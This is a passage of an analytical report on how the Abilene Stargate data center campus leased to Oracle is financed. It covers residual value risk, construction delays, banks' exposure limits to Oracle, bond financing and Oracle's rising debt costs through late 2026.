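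According to TBPN Digest's summary, Lochmiller answers that a large cluster remains useful after its first job, because a campus built to train models can later run them for users. The argument is good on demand for computing, though a customer running models may prefer newer or better-located sites. The strongest protection is probably the site's electricity, because power connections of this size are slow to obtain. A future tenant might want the site for its power even if it had to replace much of the equipment. The owners would not keep all of that value, because Lancium owns the land and the ground lease limits how long they can use it.

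Meta took on some of this risk at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), Meta gave a residual value guarantee along with its leases on the roughly $27 billion development. Under such a guarantee, a tenant that leaves pays the owners if the property is worth less than an agreed amount. No similar guarantee from Oracle appears in the law firm's notices on Abilene. Without one, the owners and any lenders the joint venture has not yet repaid bear any fall in the buildings' value.

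### Passing the risk to the trust's shareholders

The net lease trust is one way individuals and institutions share in the equity risk. It sells shares privately and uses the money to buy properties with long leases. The trust's shares gain value if Abilene earns more than expected and lose value if it earns less.

The joint venture's debt magnifies both. If the $15 billion campus lost 10 percent of its value, the lenders would still be owed $9.4 billion, so the $1.5 billion loss would reduce the $5.6 billion of equity by 27 percent. The trust's shareholders would lose about $270 million for each $1 billion that the trust had in the venture.

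The trust's other properties would limit the effect of a $270 million loss, which would equal about 2 percent of its total assets. Blue Owl's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Webcast* (2026) put those assets at $12.6 billion, with about 600 tenants and leases that averaged 19 years. But if one investment is large enough to need its own audited accounts, the trust is less diversified than its number of tenants suggests.

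The trust's other properties should be safe from Abilene's lenders unless the trust gave those lenders a guarantee. Goodwin (2025), a general guide from a law firm, explains that lenders to a property trust have full recourse to the trust, while loans to a single property are usually secured only by that property. Without a guarantee, the trust would at worst lose its whole stake in Abilene and keep the rest of its portfolio.

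Shareholders worried about Abilene cannot sell on an exchange. According to Blue Owl, they can ask the trust to buy back their shares during a quarterly window that opens at the start of February, May, August and November and closes early the following month. Trusts of this kind usually cap quarterly buybacks, often at about 5 percent of net assets, so if many shareholders want to leave at once, buying them all out could take many quarters. The trust pays its net asset value per share, which depends partly on estimates of what buildings like Abilene's are worth. If those estimates are too high, shareholders who leave early are overpaid at the expense of those who stay.

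## What happened to the campus and to lenders' appetite, September 2025 to December 2026

Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025 that phase one was live. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), an article in a project finance magazine, counts both buildings as operational from that month. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a research group's timeline based on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, gives the same month for the first building but late December for the second. Images from September 26 still showed trucks and construction equipment beside the second building, and a state filing gave December 24 as the expected completion date for its data halls. Three months of the estimated rent on one building is about $30 million.

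The table follows Epoch AI's timeline for the whole campus.

| Date | Buildings running | Power for computers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement, satellite images |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | State filing, satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to analysts |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |

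The buildings in phase two are 103 megawatts each, no larger than those in phase one, so the 1.2 gigawatts usually given for the campus must include more than the computers' power.

The owners had expected phase two to be running by mid-2026, but completion was later reported as due at the end of the year. As of June, Oracle had delivered 42 percent of the campus's capacity, according to The Next Web. By September 10 it had delivered six buildings, or 75 percent, according to *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026), which covered Oracle's call with analysts. Oracle installed 131,000 chips at Abilene that quarter, nearly twice as many as in the quarter before. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, according to *甲骨文电话会* (龙), a Chinese report on the same call.

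Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI infers that they were running by November 1, because building 8 looked about as far along in March 2026 as building 3 had the previous September, and building 3 needed roughly seven more months. Such estimates can be too early. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed four buildings as operating, while Oracle was still reporting 200 megawatts, the capacity of two. As of December 2026, at least six buildings are running, and the other two are either running or close to it.

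The delay looks cheap so far. At an illustrative rate of 7 percent, interest on each building's share of the May 2025 loan is about $7 million a month. If two buildings were two months late and two were four months late, the extra interest would be about $80 million, less than 1 percent of phase two's budget.

Oracle had to take over six buildings from the joint venture before it could deliver them to OpenAI, so it has probably begun paying rent on them, unless the leases include rent-free months. The delivery figures do not show whether rent has begun on the last two, or whether the joint venture has repaid, extended or refinanced JPMorgan's loans. With all eight buildings finished and earning rent, the joint venture could offer long-term lenders a much safer loan than the one JPMorgan made. But those lenders would still be relying on Oracle, and by late 2026 many of them were already heavily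 exposed to it.

Lancium, which owns the land, borrowed separately. In October 2025 it closed its first debt financing, a $600 million deal to support the first 1.2 gigawatts. According to PFI, the deal consisted of a $350 million loan and a $250 million standby letter of credit, both due in September 2029, with the Spanish bank Santander as administrative agent. A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a third party if its customer does not, so Lancium borrowed only $350 million in cash. Lenders received the deal well, but within six months PFI was reporting a much harder market.

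### The $38 billion of loans and the banks' limits

The largest test of that market was a $38 billion loan package for two campuses, in Texas and Wisconsin, that the developer Vantage Data Centers is building for Oracle. The Texas campus is in Shackelford County, near Abilene, but it has a different owner and its loans are separate from the joint venture's. The Vantage loans carry a margin of 2.5 percentage points over SOFR and could run for up to six years. In March 2026 the banks were still syndicating them. Some project financiers told PFI that data center deals were so large and frequent that they might fill the financiers' entire loan book, and banks trying to sell loans on were "finding a tough crowd".

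PFI compares the package with a loan of up to $1 billion that Morgan Stanley made to Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner whose revenue fell by more than a third in 2025. Core Scientific paid the same margin, but its loan lasts one year. Lenders were evidently willing to finance a much weaker company if it would repay them quickly.

Exposure limits help explain why loans to a company like Oracle became hard to sell. A bank's limit for Oracle has to cover both the loans that Oracle's rent repays and the bank's share of any credit line to Oracle itself, such as the $10 billion line Oracle signed in March 2026. If Oracle stopped paying rent, all of its landlords would be in trouble in the same month, even if they were otherwise unconnected.

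Suppose a bank makes ten loans of $1 billion to projects with ten unrelated tenants, each with a 3 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 0.3 percent. If one tenant leases all ten projects, the chance that all ten loans go bad at once is 3 percent. The bank's average loss is the same in both cases, but only the second could threaten the bank.

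The loans for Abilene, the two Vantage campuses and the Oracle site in New Mexico total about $65 billion. If 30 banks were each willing to hold $2 billion of Oracle risk, they could take $60 billion, leaving $5 billion without a buyer even if every bank considered every project sound. Banks can lend more when borrowers repay their construction loans with money from other sources, so a slow refinancing at one site can delay lending to the next.

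*AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a strongly bearish essay on Oracle's credit, cites reports that the $18 billion New Mexico loan has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. A bank that sold $1 billion of it at that price would lose $100 million, ten times a 1 percent arranging fee. A buyer at 90 cents would earn about three percentage points a year more than the original lender if the borrower repaid in full after four years.

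In September an analyst also asked Oracle about construction delays at two of these sites, in Wisconsin and New Mexico. The New Mexico project was still applying for an air permit, and the Wisconsin developers were working with the state's power regulator on a grid connection. Magouyrk replied that large sites open in stages over many quarters, so a delay at one does not cause a sudden shortfall, and that neither site would affect Oracle's forecasts for the year. His answer matters more to Oracle's shareholders than to the banks that lent for those buildings, since each loan depends on its own site opening.

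### The expansion that Oracle and OpenAI dropped

Oracle and OpenAI had planned to take a further 800 megawatts next to the eight buildings. In early March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that they had dropped the plan after negotiations dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the site from Crusoe, and Nvidia helped bring the two together. Microsoft eventually took the site, leasing the two expansion buildings from Crusoe, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry *OpenAI*. Epoch AI puts the adjoining site's capacity at 900 megawatts.

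Some reports blamed the lenders, saying they had balked at Oracle as the tenant. According to PFI, the companies walked away because the site was difficult to finance, even though it had attracted lenders to Lancium in October. The other explanation is that OpenAI no longer wanted the capacity there. Epoch AI describes the change as OpenAI's decision to direct the capacity to other locations.

Microsoft's lease involved the same developer, land and part of the Texas grid, so none of those can have been the main obstacle. The tenant changed, and Microsoft has a top credit rating, so lenders' concerns about Oracle could explain the switch. But OpenAI not wanting the site would explain it equally well, because the site would then also have gone to someone else. Lenders seem unlikely to have refused outright to lend against Oracle's rent, because Oracle was to own the computers at most of OpenAI's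 other planned US sites, and moving the capacity elsewhere would often have meant asking lenders to accept the same tenant again. They may have asked for terms that made Abilene less attractive than the alternatives, at a time when OpenAI's plans were already shifting.

The episode is mildly good news for the joint venture, which might one day have to replace Oracle, because Microsoft took the neighboring site within months. But Microsoft was leasing new buildings rather than old ones that another company had left.

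### Blue Owl, Michigan and the turn to bonds

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not fund a later Oracle campus, in Michigan, after lenders had pushed for stricter terms. Oracle responded that the developer, Related Digital, had chosen a different equity partner from several candidates. Both accounts can be true, since stricter loan terms lower the return on equity and some investors will accept a lower return than others.

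Business Insider published a similar report about Pennsylvania, saying that Blue Owl could not line up financing for a campus leased to CoreWeave. Blue Owl called the report incorrect. It said it was obliged only to provide about $500 million of bridge financing, a short-term loan, through March 2026, and that this commitment remained in place. By that account Blue Owl had not broken a commitment, but its statement leaves open whether outside lenders had been hard to find.

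In Michigan, a bond financing led by PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, replaced money that banks would normally have lent. Bonds suit this kind of project in some ways. Insurers and pension funds want many years of income, which a 15-year lease can provide, and bank loans have not used up these investors' own limits.

Investors can reach those limits too. Oracle had about $117 billion of debt in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate bonds in June 2026, more than any other company outside finance, according to The Next Web. An investor that already owns a lot of Oracle's bonds takes on more of the same risk when it buys a bond repaid from Oracle's rent.

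Smaller developers also used Oracle leases to help sell bonds. In March 2026 Applied Digital raised $2.15 billion at roughly 7 percent for a 200-megawatt data center in North Dakota. It had paid about 10 percent on another bond four months earlier. An Oracle subsidiary has leased the North Dakota building for 15 years, but the rating agencies still placed the bonds three notches below investment grade, apparently because a good tenant did not offset the project's other risks.

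### Oracle's cash and the price of its debt

Oracle's accounts show why lenders became more careful. In the year to May 2026, its operations produced $32.0 billion in cash, and it spent $55.7 billion on buildings and equipment, mainly for data centers. Oracle (2026) reported the difference as negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion, compared with about negative $0.4 billion a year earlier. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity to cover the gap and build up cash. Its total borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of the annual report.

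Contracted revenue grew even faster. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) put the revenue it had under contract but had not yet earned at $638 billion, up from $138 billion a year earlier. For the quarter to August, Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion in contracted revenue and free cash flow of negative $5 billion. Oracle expects to earn about half of the contracted revenue within three years. Some customers pay in advance for chips or supply their own, which reduces what Oracle has to borrow. Oracle valued those arrangements at $75 billion in June.

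Oracle said in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026. On November 2 it launched a sale of $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares. A week earlier it had promised to limit new fundraising to $20 billion until the end of its 2030 fiscal year. The sale used the whole allowance at once, according to ServerNews' *Oracle исчерпала многомиллиардный лимит на привлечение заёмных средств* (2026), a Russian trade report. In *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds*, Hess (2026) took the fall in Oracle's share price as a sign that investors were growing wary of debt taken on before the AI revenue arrives.

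Oracle was able to raise money, but it was expensive. It sold the shares 11 percent below their previous close, and the fixed-rate bonds pay between 7 and 8.65 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Oracle had paid 5.875 percent to borrow for 20 years in September 2025 and 6.55 percent in February 2026. If the 8.65 percent is for the longest bonds, which also run for 20 years, its 20-year borrowing cost rose by almost three percentage points in 14 months. On November 20 the company said it now had all the funding it needed to carry out its OpenAI contract, including planned financing from suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

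Investors were more generous to Crusoe, whose $3.9 billion funding round in September 2026 valued it at about 11 times its 2024 valuation. In June it had reported contracts for 4.9 gigawatts of data centers, four times the size of the Abilene campus, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Crusoe also said it had paused a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming at a customer's request, but *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026) reported that the company had failed to win customers for the site, including Google. The funding round shows that investors still wanted a share of Crusoe's growth, but it is weaker evidence of lenders' appetite, because lenders earn only their interest however much the company grows.

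### Long leases and concentrated risk

Fitch, which rated Applied Digital's bonds, found that cash from the 15-year Oracle lease was "sufficient to repay the debt, eliminating renewal risk". The bondholders also have first claim on nearly all the project's assets and a reserve that covers six months of payments. Similar reasoning applies to Abilene, where the estimated rent could just about repay JPMorgan's loans over 15 years. But Applied Digital's bonds fall due after five years, so the rent can repay the debt only if lenders refinance it along the way.

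Demand for computing has also held up. Magouyrk said in September that customers were using 97.9 percent of Oracle's AI chips, and that Oracle had rented out chips whose contracts ended that quarter again at prices 20 percent higher. Most of those chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence that old chips don't quickly become worthless, although Oracle bought them before the boom and in far smaller numbers than it has installed at Abilene. Hundreds of thousands of similar chips could be harder to rent out if their contracts ended at the same time.

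Critics worry about how much the project depends on Oracle, which in turn depends on OpenAI. Dubitsky attributes about 45 percent of Oracle's contracted revenue, or roughly $300 billion, to OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors found no such breakdown in Oracle's filings or in either company's statements, but treats the widely reported figure as a reasonable estimate. The same analysis cites a warning in Oracle's annual report that data center leases typically do not match customer contracts in length or pricing. Abilene's lease, for example, runs 15 years, while customer contracts last an estimated five years.

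Oracle has signed many more such leases. *Oracle Lease Commits*, by the credit research firm CreditSights, reported $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $100 billion one quarter earlier. These leases stay off the balance sheet until they start, which helps explain why analysts disagree so widely about Oracle's debts. CreditSights put Oracle's net debt at 2.8 times annual earnings in late 2025, while Dubitsky calculates 9.3 times and argues that the company's rating should be six notches lower.

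S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, in July 2026, while Moody's and Fitch rated the November bonds one notch higher, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市* (2026), a Chinese financial report. The prices of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against default, implied more risk than these ratings. Dubitsky reports that protection on Oracle's debt cost about 3 percent of the insured amount a year in mid-November, up from under 0.6 percent a year earlier. If creditors recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a common assumption, that price would correspond to a default risk of about 5 percent a year. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of protection charge extra for taking on risk, and banks near their exposure limits have a reason to buy protection whatever they think of Oracle.

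The concentration argument is the stronger of the two for a lender considering one more loan, because even a well-drafted lease does not spread the risk of a single tenant. Concentration also affects lenders who committed early, because a lease does not normally stop the tenant from borrowing more or renting elsewhere. The new leases that CreditSights counted are more than 12 times the highest estimate of Oracle's total rent at Abilene. Anyone refinancing the campus will judge Oracle as it is now. If new lenders wanted 8.5 percent, close to the top rate on Oracle's November bonds, and capped debt payments at $1 billion a year, the owners would have to put in about $1.1 billion of their own money.
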